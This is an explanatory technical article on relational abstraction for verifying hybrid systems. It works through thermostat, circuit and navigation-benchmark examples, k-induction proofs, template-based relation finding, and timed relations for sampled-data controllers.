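# Relational abstractions for hybrid systems: the work of Sriram Sankaranarayanan and Ashish Tiwari

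## What a relational abstraction is

Relational abstraction is a method for proving that a system which combines digital control with physical motion never enters a dangerous state. It replaces the differential equations in the system's model with relations between a state and the states that can follow it, so that tools made for discrete programs can complete the proof. Sriram Sankaranarayanan, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, and Ashish Tiwari, then at the research institute SRI International, introduced it in *Relational Abstractions for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2011). The method belongs to formal verification, the part of computer science that establishes properties of systems by proof rather than by testing.

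### Hybrid systems and their safety

A hybrid system is a system whose state changes continuously under differential equations and also makes instantaneous jumps. The usual small example is a thermostat, which Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* models with a single real variable x for the temperature. The model has two modes, which are discrete operating conditions with their own differential equations. In the mode Off the temperature falls according to dx/dt = −0.1x, and in the mode On it rises according to dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x. The system starts in Off at 20 degrees. The heater may switch on as soon as x drops below 19, and it may switch off as soon as x exceeds 21. Each mode also has an invariant, a region in which the continuous state must stay while the system is in that mode. The invariant is x ≥ 18 for Off and x ≤ 22 for On, which forces the heater to switch before the temperature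 leaves that region. The heater can switch on at any moment while the temperature falls from 19 to 18 degrees, so even this simple model has infinitely many possible runs from its one initial state.

A safety property states that no reachable state is bad. For the thermostat, an obvious safety property is that the temperature always stays between 18 and 22 degrees. The mode invariants alone do not guarantee this, since Off has no upper limit and On has no lower one. Requirements about duration can also be written as safety properties if the model has variables that measure it. In *HyTech*, Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi add a clock and a stopwatch to a similar thermostat to express the requirement that the heater run for less than two thirds of the first hour as a condition on those two variables.

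Simulation can find a bad run but cannot prove that none exists. In their 2022 survey, *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulate a four-mode system from 5,000 random starting points, and only six of the runs ever enter one particular mode. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a bad state is reachable, even for systems with three variables that change at constant rates within each region of the state space.

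Practical tools therefore compute enclosures that may be too large, usually flowpipes. A flowpipe encloses all states reachable from a starting set over a span of time. For linear dynamics, a tool first encloses the states reachable within one short time step in a convex set. It moves that set forward step by step, removes whatever lies outside the mode invariant, and intersects the result with the conditions for a jump. The jump takes the states in this intersection to a new starting set in a new mode, where the computation begins again. A thermostat switches between its modes forever, and each return to Off can start from a slightly different set of temperatures, so the tool has to recompute the flowpipe for dx/dt = −0.1x each time.

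Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari blamed this repetition for a gap they had observed between tools for integrating linear equations over sets, which had become remarkably efficient, and model checkers that relied on the same techniques, which lagged well behind. They hypothesised that the problem resembles one in program analysis. An analyser that re-analyses a function at every call, with different arguments each time, may handle each call quickly and still fail on the whole program. The remedy is to summarise the function once, as a relation between its inputs and outputs, and use that summary at every call. In a hybrid system, the mode corresponds to the function and the state on entry corresponds to the arguments. The repetition is still a concern for flowpipe tools. *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (2025) describes an algorithm that stores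 each flowpipe in a table and looks it up when the same mode recurs with the same starting set, whereas a summary of the mode would cover every starting set.

### Replacing the equations by a relation

Take one mode, with mode invariant X and differential equations dx/dt = F(x), where x may be a vector of n real variables. A trajectory τ is a solution of these equations that stays inside X from time 0 up to some time T. A relation R between states is a relational abstraction of the mode if

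(τ(0), τ(t)) ∈ R for every trajectory τ and every time t with 0 ≤ t < T.

R thus contains every pair (state, later state) that the continuous dynamics can produce, and possibly more. It is an untimed relation: it covers all future times without recording how much time passed. (Later variants fix the elapsed time at one sampling period, or keep it as a variable.)

Such relations are easy to find for the thermostat. In Off mode, the rate −0.1x is negative at every temperature the mode invariant permits, so x' ≤ x, where x' is the later temperature. In On mode, the rate 5 − 0.1x is at least 2.8 as long as x ≤ 22, so x' ≥ x. Both relations follow from the sign of the differential equation's right-hand side, without solving the equation. Harder dynamics require methods that search for sets the trajectories never leave.

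To abstract a whole hybrid system, one replaces the equations of each mode with such a relation and keeps the jumps unchanged. A step of the new system is either an original jump or a pair from the current mode's relation. The new system has no continuous dynamics, but a state still consists of a mode and n real numbers, so the result is a discrete system with infinitely many states. Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari acknowledge that computing R involves twice as many variables as the original mode, since each variable now has an old and a new value, and that a careless choice of R can discard information needed for the safety proof.

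### Proofs and counterexamples

Tools for systems with infinitely many states work with formulas, because they cannot visit every state one by one. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula over, for example, real numbers. Given "x > 3 and y > 0 and x + y < 2", it would report that no values satisfy the formula. Let I(s) be the formula for "s is an initial state", T(s, s') for "the system can go from s to s' in one step", and P(s) for "s is safe".

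Bounded model checking is a search for a violation within a fixed number of steps. For each number of steps j up to the bound, one gives the solver the formula

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sⱼ₋₁, sⱼ) ∧ ¬P(sⱼ).

If the formula is satisfiable, the values that satisfy it give a counterexample. If it is unsatisfiable for every j, there is no violation within the bound. On a relational abstraction, the bound limits the number of steps, not the time, because one step can represent a stay of any length in a mode. Flowpipe methods, by contrast, mostly work up to a finite time horizon.

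Proving safety for runs of every length requires induction. A proof by k-induction shows that the first k steps are safe and that any k consecutive safe states are followed by another safe state. The SMT solver checks both parts by searching for values that violate them.

With k = 1 this is ordinary induction, which is enough for the thermostat. The initial temperature, 20 degrees, lies between 18 and 22. Now suppose a state satisfies 18 ≤ x ≤ 22. If the heater is off, the relation gives x' ≤ x ≤ 22 and the mode invariant gives x' ≥ 18. If the heater is on, the relation gives x' ≥ x ≥ 18 and the mode invariant gives x' ≤ 22. A jump does not change the temperature. So the next state also satisfies the bounds, and by induction every reachable state does.

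Often k = 1 is too weak. *Using Dynamic Analysis to Generate Disjunctive Invariants* (2019) gives the example of a machine that starts with x = 0, y = 1, z = 2. At each step, x takes the value of y, y that of z, and z that of x. The property x ≠ y always holds, but ordinary induction fails to prove it because the state (0, 1, 1) satisfies the property and its successor (1, 1, 0) does not. The machine never reaches (0, 1, 1), but the induction step cannot exclude it. 3-induction succeeds because it assumes three consecutive safe states, which together imply that all three values differ. For some true properties, no k suffices. Tools typically raise k step by step, and this process may never end, as *ReLIC* (2021) notes for one such tool, so the user sets a limit in advance.

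The definition of R includes t = 0, so R contains every pair (x, x). If a flow of zero length counts as a step, a safe state can repeat k times before a bad one follows, and k-induction with a larger k proves nothing more than with k = 1. Larger values help only if the encoding prevents this repetition, for instance by treating a flow and the jump after it as a single step.

If the abstraction cannot reach a bad state, the real system cannot either, because every run of the real system is also a run of the abstraction. Each piece of a run between two jumps is a trajectory of one mode, so its two endpoints form a pair in that mode's relation, and the jumps are the same in both systems. The abstraction can also reach any bad state in the middle of a piece, because the definition covers every t and not just the moment of the next jump.

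The converse fails. Suppose the relation for Off in the thermostat kept only x' ≥ 18. This is a valid relational abstraction, since every real cooling step satisfies it. But it also contains the pair (20, 30), so bounded model checking would report a violation in which the room heats up by ten degrees with the heater off. A violation that exists in the abstraction but not in the real system is called a spurious counterexample. As Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari write, "the counterexamples may be spurious, but the proofs are not". Henzinger and colleagues had made the same trade-off in HyTech, where the user approximates a complicated system by a simpler one and has to refine the approximation if the error trajectory turns out to be impossible.

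### Relations that lose nothing

A relational abstraction is complete if it contains no pair that the real dynamics cannot produce. Take a mode with dx/dt = 2 and dy/dt = −3. After time t the state is x' = x + 2t, y' = y − 3t. Solving both equations for t and equating the results removes time from the description:

x' − x ≥ 0 and (x' − x)/2 = −(y' − y)/3.

The state (4, 4) is reachable from (0, 10) because both sides of the equation equal 2. The state (4, 5) is not reachable, because x would need 2 units of time to get there and y only 5/3. The inequality rules out negative elapsed time. Without it, the relation would also contain the step from (0, 10) to (−2, 13), which lies one unit in the past.

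The same elimination works for every multirate automaton, a hybrid system whose variables each change at a constant nonzero rate within a mode, and for timed automata, where all the variables are clocks and every rate is 1. It extends to rectangular automata, which fix only a range for each rate. If x grows at between 1 and 2 units per second, an increase of 4 takes between 2 and 4 seconds. If y grows at between 3 and 4 units per second, an increase of 6 takes between 1.5 and 2 seconds. Both increases can happen together in 2 seconds, and the complete relation requires that such a common duration exist. Linear hybrid automata, in which each mode constrains the rates by linear inequalities, also have complete relations. "Linear" here refers only to the constraints on the rates, and Henzinger and colleagues point out that even dx/dt = x falls outside the class.

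When every mode has a complete relation, the abstraction reaches exactly the states that the real system reaches, so it produces no spurious counterexamples. It is then what Henzinger calls the time-abstract transition system, which keeps the start and end of each flow and drops its duration. Verification is still not easy, because the undecidability result above concerns systems with constant rates, which translate without loss. The difficulty carries over to the discrete system, where k-induction may still fail.

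With dynamics that depend on the state, the trouble is to write the exact relation down. Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari remark that linear differential equations "can fail to have complete abstractions". The set of all (state, later state) pairs always exists, of course, so the remark has to concern formulas that a solver can handle. They do give an exact formula for one family. Let dxᵢ/dt = λᵢxᵢ for each variable, with every λᵢ rational and nonzero. All the λᵢ are then integer multiples cᵢλ of one positive rational λ. The solution is xᵢ' = e^(cᵢλt)·xᵢ, and with r = e^(λt) this becomes

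xᵢ' = r^(cᵢ)·xᵢ for all i, for some r ≥ 1.

The paper prints the condition as r > 0, which is too loose because values of r below 1 correspond to negative time. With dx/dt = x and dy/dt = −2y, for example, the state (1, 4) leads to (2, 1) at r = 2, but r = 1/2 would add (1/2, 16), an earlier state. The looser condition is still sound, but not complete. The relation is nonlinear under either condition. Eliminating r from the example leaves (x')²y' = x²y. SMT solvers are best at linear arithmetic, meaning Boolean combinations of linear inequalities, so a user may well prefer a coarser relation that stays within it.

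### Earlier methods built on relations or abstraction

Program analysis already used relations between a state and a later state before 2011. Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Transition Invariants* (2004), define a transition invariant as a relation that contains every pair of states in which a program can pass through the first and later reach the second. They use it to prove termination: a program terminates if and only if it has a transition invariant that is a finite union of relations that each have no infinite chains. *Transition Invariants Revisited* (Beyer, Jankola and Lingsch-Rosenfeld, 2026) bases a format for justifying termination proofs on transition invariants, and eleven verification tools produced such justifications in the 2026 software-verification competition. While a transition invariant covers the whole program, a relational abstraction covers a single stay in a single mode,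 and it replaces the differential equations so that another method can prove safety.

Podelski and Wagner came closer in *Model Checking of Hybrid Systems* (2006) by deriving relations between states of a hybrid system. They wanted to verify stability, meaning that every trajectory eventually enters a given region and stays there. They build a second system with two copies of every variable. Both copies evolve together until, at some jump, the first copy freezes and the second continues, so each reachable state of the doubled system records an earlier and a later state of the original. They then run an existing reachability tool such as PHAVer on the doubled system and examine the resulting relations. Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari wanted to avoid this reachability computation because it takes a lot of computing time, so they derive a relation for each mode separately, before analyzing the whole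 system.

Predicate abstraction, the more established way to make a hybrid system discrete, simplifies the states by keeping only the truth values of a few chosen statements, which makes the state space finite. Slides on SRI's *HybridSAL*, a tool that supports both approaches, compare them on dx/dt = −x, starting at x = 5. An abstraction that records only whether x is positive, zero or negative can prove that x never becomes negative. The relation "0 ≤ x' ≤ x or 0 ≥ x' ≥ x" proves that x stays between 0 and 5. Adding the statement x ≤ 5 to the finite abstraction would give the same bound, but a different starting value would need a different statement, whereas the relation holds from any starting value.

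## Building untimed relations and testing them

### Two copies of the state

A relational abstraction is a set of pairs of states, whereas most methods for analysing differential equations look for sets of single states. Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari get around this by treating each pair as one state of a larger system. Write x₀ for the starting state and x for the later one. In the larger system both are variables, with

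dx₀/dt = 0 and dx/dt = F(x),

and the system may start anywhere in the mode invariant X, provided that x = x₀. The copy x₀ stays frozen while x follows the dynamics of the mode. After time t the larger system is therefore in the state (τ(0), τ(t)), where τ is a trajectory of the original mode. Unlike in Podelski and Wagner's method, each mode has a doubled system of its own, without jumps.

The construction relies on the lemma that R is a relational abstraction of the mode if and only if R contains every state that the doubled system can reach from a start with x = x₀. The proof is that every run of the doubled system from such a start has the form (τ(0), τ(t)) for a trajectory τ, every trajectory gives such a run, and a relational abstraction must, by definition, contain all of these pairs.

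Computing the reachable states exactly is rarely possible, so one looks for a positive invariant, a set of states that the dynamics never leave once inside. If a positive invariant of the doubled system contains all pairs (x, x), it contains everything reachable from them and is a relational abstraction. But a relational abstraction need not be a positive invariant. In the thermostat's Off mode, take the relation x ≤ x₀ and add the single pair (19, 25). The result is still a relational abstraction, because adding pairs keeps it sound, but the room cools and the flow moves from (19, 25) to (19, 24.9), which is not in the relation. A search for positive invariants can therefore miss valid relations.

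### Checking a proposed relation

Suppose someone proposes a relation R in the form g₁(x₀, x) ≤ 0, …, gₘ(x₀, x) ≤ 0, where the functions gⱼ are differentiable. Under mild technical conditions on these functions, two checks are enough to show that R is a relational abstraction:

- Initialization: R contains the pair (x, x) for every x in X.
- Flow preservation: wherever gⱼ = 0 and the other inequalities hold, gⱼ is decreasing along the flow, that is, (∂gⱼ/∂x)·F(x) < 0.

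To leave R, a trajectory would have to reach a point where some gⱼ equals 0 and then raise gⱼ above 0, which flow preservation rules out. Neither check requires solving the differential equations. The second check can also be done in reverse, by holding the later state fixed and running the earlier one backwards in time.

Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari illustrate the checks with an electrical circuit. It has a switch that closes when the voltage VC across a capacitor exceeds 4 volts and opens when VC drops below 1 volt. With the switch open, VC and the voltage VL across an inductor follow

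dVC/dt = 5 − VC − VL and dVL/dt = −5 + VC − VL,

and the mode invariant keeps both between −10 and 10. One proposed inequality is VC + 5VL ≤ VC0 + 50, where VC0 is the starting value of VC. For initialization, set VC = VC0 and VL = VL0. The inequality reduces to 5VL0 ≤ 50, which is true because no voltage exceeds 10.

For flow preservation, the derivative of VC + 5VL is 4VC − 6VL − 20. This is positive at some points, for instance at VC = 10 and VL = 0, but only the boundary matters, where VC + 5VL = VC0 + 50. Solving that equation for VL and substituting gives

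5.2VC − 1.2VC0 − 80.

The largest possible value is −16, at VC = 10 and VC0 = −10, so the flow always points back into the relation and cannot cross the boundary.

The full relation has two more inequalities, 4VL ≤ VL0 + 30 and 2VL − 3VC ≤ 2VL0 + 30. The second shows why the rule allows each inequality to be checked using the others. It fails by itself because at VL0 = −10, VL = 10 and VC = 10/3, both sides are equal and the left side is rising. The first inequality excludes this point, since it limits VL to 5 when VL0 = −10. At the remaining points where the two sides are equal, the derivative of the left side is at most −20.

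The inequality 4VL ≤ VL0 + 30 narrowly fails the strict condition, although the paper reports that it passes. The derivative of 4VL is 0 at VC = 10, VL = 5 and VL0 = −10, so an SMT solver would return this point as a counterexample. The relation is still valid, because VC is falling there and the derivative immediately becomes negative.

### Finding a relation with templates

An automatic search for relations starts from a template, a formula with unknown coefficients. For the thermostat's Off mode, the template could be a(x − x₀) ≥ 0 with a unknown. Initialization holds for any a, because the left side is 0 when x = x₀. Flow preservation requires −0.1ax > 0 for every x ≥ 18, which holds exactly when a < 0. Quantifier elimination performs this last step in general, turning a condition that must hold for every state into an equivalent condition on the coefficients alone. It returns a range,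 such as a < 0, so someone still has to choose a value, and a = −1 gives the familiar x ≤ x₀. Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari made these choices by hand in their experiments.

Quantifier elimination over the real numbers often takes a lot of computation, and doubling the variables makes it harder. In *Verification and Synthesis Using Real Quantifier Elimination*, Sturm and Tiwari report that off-the-shelf procedures failed on many of their problems, so they combined three established programs. With that combination, Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari found the linear inequalities for all modes of all their benchmarks in 60 milliseconds. The time rose to 6.7 seconds with a template in which the relation applies only to certain starting states. They attribute the low times to the small size of the benchmarks, which have four variables (eight after doubling) and simple linear dynamics. The times therefore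 give little indication of how long the search would take on larger systems.

Another way to remove the "for every state" uses Farkas' lemma. It guarantees that if a linear inequality holds wherever certain others do, one can derive it by multiplying those others by suitable numbers and adding the results. The bound of −16 above comes from such a sum, with multipliers 1.2 for the boundary equation, 5.2 for VC ≤ 10 and 1.2 for VC0 ≥ −10. A solver can look for the multipliers and the template's coefficients together, but some constraints then contain products of the two and are nonlinear.

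The 2011 experiments used three templates. The affine template is a linear inequality between old and new values, in practice usually of the form a·(x − x₀) ≥ a₀, where a is a vector. Affine relations take little computation to find, but they are coarse. For example, if the circuit starts at VC = 4 and VL = 0, close to its resting point at VC = 5 and VL = 0, the three inequalities above still allow VL to reach 7.5.

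The eigen template exploits the structure of linear dynamics dx/dt = Ax. Let c be an eigenvector of the transposed matrix Aᵀ with a real eigenvalue λ, so that Aᵀc = λc, and let p = c·x. Then

dp/dt = c·(Ax) = (Aᵀc)·x = λ(c·x) = λp,

and so p(t) = p(0)e^(λt). This weighted sum of the variables evolves independently of everything else in the system. It never changes sign. It moves away from 0 if λ > 0, towards 0 if λ < 0, and stays constant if λ = 0. For λ > 0 the relation is

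p ≥ p₀ > 0 or p ≤ p₀ < 0 or p = p₀ = 0,

and for λ < 0 one swaps p and p₀. Although p changes exponentially, the relation consists only of linear inequalities, which suits SMT solvers.

Tiwari (2011), in *HybridSAL Relational Abstractor*, the documentation of a tool that builds such relations, gives an example with two variables x and y:

dx/dt = x − y and dy/dt = −x − y.

The system starts at (1, 2), the mode invariant is y ≥ 0, and the goal is to prove that x never becomes negative. Ordinary induction fails because (0, 1) is a safe state from which x immediately falls below 0. The matrix has eigenvalues √2 and −√2, and for √2 the weighted sum is p = 0.9239x − 0.3827y. Since p starts at about 0.16 and grows, 0.9239x is always at least 0.3827y + 0.16, and since y ≥ 0, x stays above 0.17. Tiwari's tool chain first proves the lemma 0.9239x ≥ 0.3827y and then derives x ≥ 0 from it.

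The same example shows how eigen relations lose precision. The eigenvalue −√2 yields a second sum, q = 0.3827x + 0.9239y, which starts at about 2.23 and shrinks towards 0. Together, the relations for p and q allow the system to reach y = 0 with any x between 0.17 and 5.83. The actual system always reaches it with x = 1, because p grows exactly as fast as q shrinks and their product stays constant, which is a nonlinear relation. In *HybridSAL Relational Abstracter*, Tiwari describes such relations but leaves them out of the tool because they are usually highly nonlinear.

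The circuit has no eigen relations at all, since its eigenvalues are the complex numbers −1 ± i. The box template can still apply in such cases. It bounds the largest weighted coordinate by its starting value:

max(a₁|x₁|, …, aₙ|xₙ|) ≤ max(a₁|x₁₀|, …, aₙ|xₙ₀|),

where x₁₀ to xₙ₀ are the starting values and the weights aᵢ are not negative. For the circuit one measures VC from its resting value of 5, and with equal weights neither |VC − 5| nor |VL| can ever exceed the larger of their two starting values. From the start at VC = 4 and VL = 0 this confines VC to the range from 4 to 6 and VL to the range from −1 to 1, far tighter than the affine bound of 7.5. Suitable weights do not always exist, but when they do, one can compute them in a time that grows only with the cube of the number of variables. The drawback comes later, in the SMT solver. Written out without max and absolute values, even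 a box relation in two variables is a list of four conditions with four alternatives each.

### The navigation benchmarks

Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari tested the templates on ten navigation problems from Fehnker and Ivančić's *Benchmarks for Hybrid Systems Verification* (2004). A vehicle moves over a rectangular grid of cells. Each cell has a target velocity, and the vehicle's actual velocity converges to the target of the cell it is in. The state has four variables, the position (x, y) and the velocity (vx, vy), and the vehicle must never enter a certain forbidden cell. In an instance that comes with the University of Illinois' *C2E2 tool*, another verifier for hybrid systems, the velocity in one cell follows

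dvx/dt = −1.2vx + 0.1vy + 2.4 and dvy/dt = 0.1vx − 1.2vy − 0.2.

The target velocity here is (2, 0). The eigenvalues for the velocity are −1.1 and −1.3, so vx + vy − 2 and vx − vy − 2 both shrink towards 0 without changing sign. The four-variable system also has the eigenvalue 0, so 1.43y + 0.1vx + 1.2vy stays constant. This relation ties the vehicle's position to its velocity, while the other two involve only velocity.

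Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari ran k-induction on the resulting abstractions, first with affine relations alone, then with eigen relations added, and finally with box relations too. In the table, "lemma" means the proof needed an auxiliary lemma, and the time includes proving that lemma.

| Problem | Affine | Affine and eigen | Affine, eigen and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| nav01–nav03 | proved, k = 5, under 1 s | proved, k = 5, about 1 s | proved, k = 5, 1.4–3.3 s |
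| nav04 | counterexample | proved with lemma, k = 4, 1.7 s | proved with lemma, k = 4, 3.2 s |
| nav05 | counterexample | proved with lemma, k = 8, 4.7 s | proved with lemma, k = 8, 16.4 s |
| nav06 | counterexample | undecided at k = 8, 18 s | undecided at k = 8, 495 s |
| nav06, modified | counterexample | proved with lemma, k = 8, 29 s | proved with lemma, k = 8, 75 s |
| nav07 | counterexample | no eigen relations exist | proved, k = 6, 6.3 s |
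| nav08 | counterexample | no eigen relations exist | counterexample |
| nav09, nav10 | counterexample | counterexample | counterexample |

Affine relations were enough only for the three easiest problems. Eigen relations removed the counterexamples for nav04 to nav06. The dynamics of nav07 and nav08 have no real eigenvalues that would yield eigen relations. Adding box relations was enough for nav07 but not for nav08. Where eigen relations existed, adding box relations proved nothing new and slowed the solver, by a factor of 27 on nav06.

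### Why some proofs failed

On nav08, nav09 and nav10, bounded model checking found a path into the forbidden cell. Such a path could be a real violation, but Sankaranarayanan, Dang and Ivančić had already proved nav08 safe with flowpipes in *Symbolic Model Checking of Hybrid Systems Using Template Polyhedra* (2008), so the relations were too coarse at least on nav08. Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari suspect that they needed relations with a richer logical structure. They had searched for one inequality at a time, which misses inequalities that are only valid together, as in the circuit, where the bound on 2VL − 3VC depends on the bound on 4VL. The number of routes a vehicle can take may also play a part. *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (2025) describes a guided search that found 136 different sequences of modes in nav10. Random simulation took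 more than 800,000 runs to find as many.

With eigen relations, the solver found no path to the forbidden cell in nav04, nav05 or nav06 up to k = 8, but it could not complete the induction step. Raising k does not always fix this, but an auxiliary lemma can, by excluding unreachable states from which the induction step would fail. Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari found such lemmas for nav04 and nav05, but not for nav06.

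On nav06, the failed induction steps pointed to spurious loops, which are sequences of states that the abstraction can repeat forever but the real vehicle cannot. A loop of safe but unreachable states with an exit to a bad state makes k-induction fail for every k, as does a repeated flow of zero length. Treating a flow and the jump after it as a single step does not exclude such loops, because in the abstraction a vehicle on the border between two cells may switch back and forth between them without moving.

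To break the loops, Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari assumed that the vehicle stays in each mode for at least 0.1 second, so it has to make some progress during each stay. If vx is at least 1 throughout a cell, for example, the relation x ≥ x₀ becomes x ≥ x₀ + 0.1. With this assumption, a slightly smaller set of initial states and an auxiliary lemma, they proved the modified nav06. They conjectured that the same assumption would remove the spurious counterexamples from the other navigation problems. But the proof doesn't cover every trajectory, since a vehicle that cuts across the corner of a cell can leave it in less than 0.1 second. In his documentation, Tiwari offers the minimum stay as an option and calls it "an unsound assumption".

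### The speed comparison

Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari report that their method was at least ten times faster on the larger problems than the flowpipe method of 2008. They compared their own times with those Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had published that year, rather than running both methods side by side. The flowpipe tool took 513 seconds on nav05 and 572 seconds on nav07, while relational abstraction took 4.7 and 6.3 seconds. A difference in hardware is unlikely to explain these gaps entirely. However, the shorter times cover only the final, successful proofs, not the search for auxiliary lemmas or the failed attempts at other values of k, one of which took 70 seconds on nav07. The flowpipe times also leave out the trial and error of choosing a time step. Neither method proved the original nav06 problem, and only the flowpipe method succeeded on nav08.

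## Relations over one sampling period, for digital controllers

A digital controller reads the plant (the physical system it controls) every Ts seconds, computes an input u, and holds that input until the next reading. Untimed relations suit this arrangement badly. Take a plant with dx/dt = x + u and a controller that sets u = −3x. If the controller could adjust u continuously, the plant would follow dx/dt = −2x and settle at 0. But with u held at −3x₀, where x₀ is the last reading, the solution is

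x(t) = (3 − 2eᵗ)x₀,

which grows without limit. From x₀ = 1 it reaches −1000 after about 6.2 seconds. A real controller would have intervened long before then, but an untimed relation still has to contain the pair (1, −1000).

*Timed Relational Abstractions for Sampled Data Control Systems* (Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari, 2012) fixes the elapsed time instead. Its timed relation connects the state at one sample to the state Ts seconds later. In the example, the relation is x' = (3 − 2e^Ts)x, and the controller works only if Ts is below ln 2, or about 0.69. At Ts = 0.5, each period multiplies x by −0.30, so the plant settles. At Ts = 1, the factor is −2.44, and x oscillates more and more widely. SRI's slides give a faster plant, dx/dt = 5x + u with u = −30x, which is stable at Ts = 0.01 but not at Ts = 0.1.

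The controller is a discrete program that takes negligible time to run. At each sample it can set the inputs, command the plant to change mode, or both. The plant can also change mode by itself between samples, for instance when a pump fails or a command arrives late over a network. Zutshi and colleagues call this an autonomous transition. Once a relation replaces the plant, the relation and the controller form one discrete system, which k-induction and bounded model checking can handle as before. Each step now lasts exactly Ts seconds, so a search through j steps covers j·Ts seconds of operation. The fixed step length also rules out the zero-length flows that weakened k-induction on untimed relations.

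### One period in a single mode

Suppose the plant stays in one mode for the whole period and has affine dynamics,

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + b,

where A and B are matrices and b is a constant vector. The solution uses the matrix exponential, defined by the series e^M = I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …. Because u is constant during the period, the derivative of e^(−tA)x is e^(−tA)(Bu + b). Integrating from 0 to Ts and multiplying by e^(Ts·A) gives

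x' = e^(Ts·A)x + P(A, Ts)(Bu + b),

with P(A, Ts) = Ts·I + Ts²A/2 + Ts³A²/6 + …. For the one-variable plant above, A = 1 and P = e^Ts − 1, so u = −3x gives x' = e^Ts·x − 3(e^Ts − 1)x, the same factor as before. Some later formulas in the paper print a minus sign before P, but the derivation and the paper's own worked numbers require a plus.

Since A and Ts are fixed, e^(Ts·A) and P(A, Ts) are constant matrices, so the relation is a linear equation in x, u and x'. It is also complete if the mode has no invariant. Untimed relations for such dynamics are rarely both linear and exact.

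Zutshi and colleagues illustrate this with a plant that has two variables and two modes, sampled every 0.2 seconds. In its first mode,

dx₁/dt = −1.5x₁ + 1.2x₂ + 1 and dx₂/dt = 1.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 0.5,

and the timed relation is

x₁' = 0.7669x₁ + 0.2140x₂ + 0.1635 and x₂' = 0.2318x₁ + 1.0700x₂ − 0.0790.

A computer can calculate these coefficients only approximately, so the exact next state may differ slightly from the one in the relation, and a proof that relies on the relation is not strictly sound. Interval arithmetic avoids this problem by computing a lower and an upper bound for each coefficient, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. In the example, the bounds differ by about 10⁻¹⁶. But the relation then becomes x' = Ex + … for some matrix E within the bounds, which is no longer linear arithmetic because it multiplies two unknowns, E and x.

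The 2012 implementation used interval bounds only for autonomous transitions. It used ordinary numerical exponentials for periods spent in a single mode, so its proofs do not rule out rounding errors. Because the intervals are so narrow, such an error would probably matter only where a safety margin is almost zero.

### A mode change between two samples

An autonomous transition is harder to handle because it can happen at any moment t within the period, and there is no general limit on how many can happen in one period. Zutshi and colleagues therefore assume that after entering a mode, the plant stays there for at least a minimum dwell time of T_D seconds before another autonomous transition can occur. This limits the number of transitions in a period to Ts/T_D, rounded up. The implementation assumes that T_D is at least Ts, so at most one transition occurs per period, and that no autonomous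 transition happens exactly at a sampling instant.

Let z be the state just before the transition and z' the state just after it. The plant spends t seconds in the first mode and Ts − t in the second, so

x = e^(−tA₁)z + P(A₁, −t)(B₁u + b₁) and
x' = e^((Ts−t)A₂)z' + P(A₂, Ts − t)(B₂u + b₂).

The first equation runs backwards in time, from the transition to the preceding sample, so both x and x' depend on the state at the transition, which the model already constrains. In the two-mode example, the plant can leave the first mode only when x₁ and x₂ both lie between 1 and 2, and the jump leaves them unchanged. So z = z', and both coordinates of z lie between 1 and 2.

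The relation between x and x' must hold for some t, z and z', but a solver handles exponentials of an unknown t poorly. The method removes t by dividing the period into M equal slices and enclosing the exponentials over each slice in interval matrices. The example uses two slices, 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Over the first, the entry of e^(−tA₁) that multiplies z₁ in the equation for x₁ lies between 0.99 and 1.17.

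Evaluating the exponential's series with intervals would give enclosures that are far too wide, because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. Goldsztejn (2009), in *On the Exponentiation of Interval Matrices*, gives the example x + xy, with x between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 0. Interval arithmetic returns the range from −1 to 1 for this expression, but the correct range from 0 to 1 for the equivalent x(1 + y). In a small matrix example, the series gives bounds of −6.3 and 6.4 for an entry that actually lies between 0.05 and 0.14. Goldsztejn's remedy, which Zutshi and colleagues adopted, is to divide the matrix by a power of two, 2ˢ, evaluate the series for the scaled matrix, and square the result s times. This gives much narrower enclosures, although computing them to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard in general.

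The next step removes z and z'. Exact quantifier elimination would typically return nonlinear inequalities, so the method again uses templates. Each template is a linear expression in x, x' and u, and the method only has to find its smallest and largest values. A natural way to choose the templates is to use the middle of the slice. If the transition happened exactly at t = 0.05, x' would equal a known linear function of x plus a constant, and it should be close to that value at other times in the slice. The paper's templates for the first slice are x₁' − 1.31x₁ − 0.25x₂ and x₂' − 0.05x₁ − 0.6x₂.

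To bound a template, one substitutes the enclosures for x and x', which leaves an expression in z and z' with interval coefficients. For the minimum, a variable that is positive takes the lower end of its coefficient's interval, and a negative one takes the upper end. Once the signs are fixed, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. An SMT solver proposes a combination of signs, a linear-programming solver finds the best value for it, and the SMT solver then looks for a solution that improves on this value. When none exists, the bound is final. For the first slice the paper obtains

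−1.0 ≤ 1.31x₁ + 0.25x₂ − x₁' ≤ 1.24 and −0.32 ≤ 0.05x₁ + 0.6x₂ − x₂' ≤ 0.51.

The relation for the transition holds when either this condition or the corresponding one for the second slice holds. The relation for the whole plant allows either a full period in one mode or a period with a transition.

These bounds are sound but loose. Under the exact dynamics, the first expression stays between about −0.25 and 0.5, so the computed range is roughly three times as wide as necessary. The interval matrices do not record that a single t determines all their entries. The printed relation also limits x' relative to x without limiting x itself, so it allows the plant to change mode from states far outside the region where it can actually do so. A template containing only x₁ would correct this, since the enclosures for the first slice already confine x₁ to between 0.62 and 2.36. More slices would narrow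 the enclosures, but each adds another case for the SMT solver to check.

### What happens between samples

A timed relation deliberately omits the states between samples, so proofs based on it cover only the sampled states. For example, the oscillator dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x completes a cycle every 2π seconds. If Ts = 2π, the timed relation is x' = x and y' = y. An oscillator that starts from (1, 0) then appears motionless, and k-induction would prove that x never drops below 0, although x reaches −1 halfway through every period.

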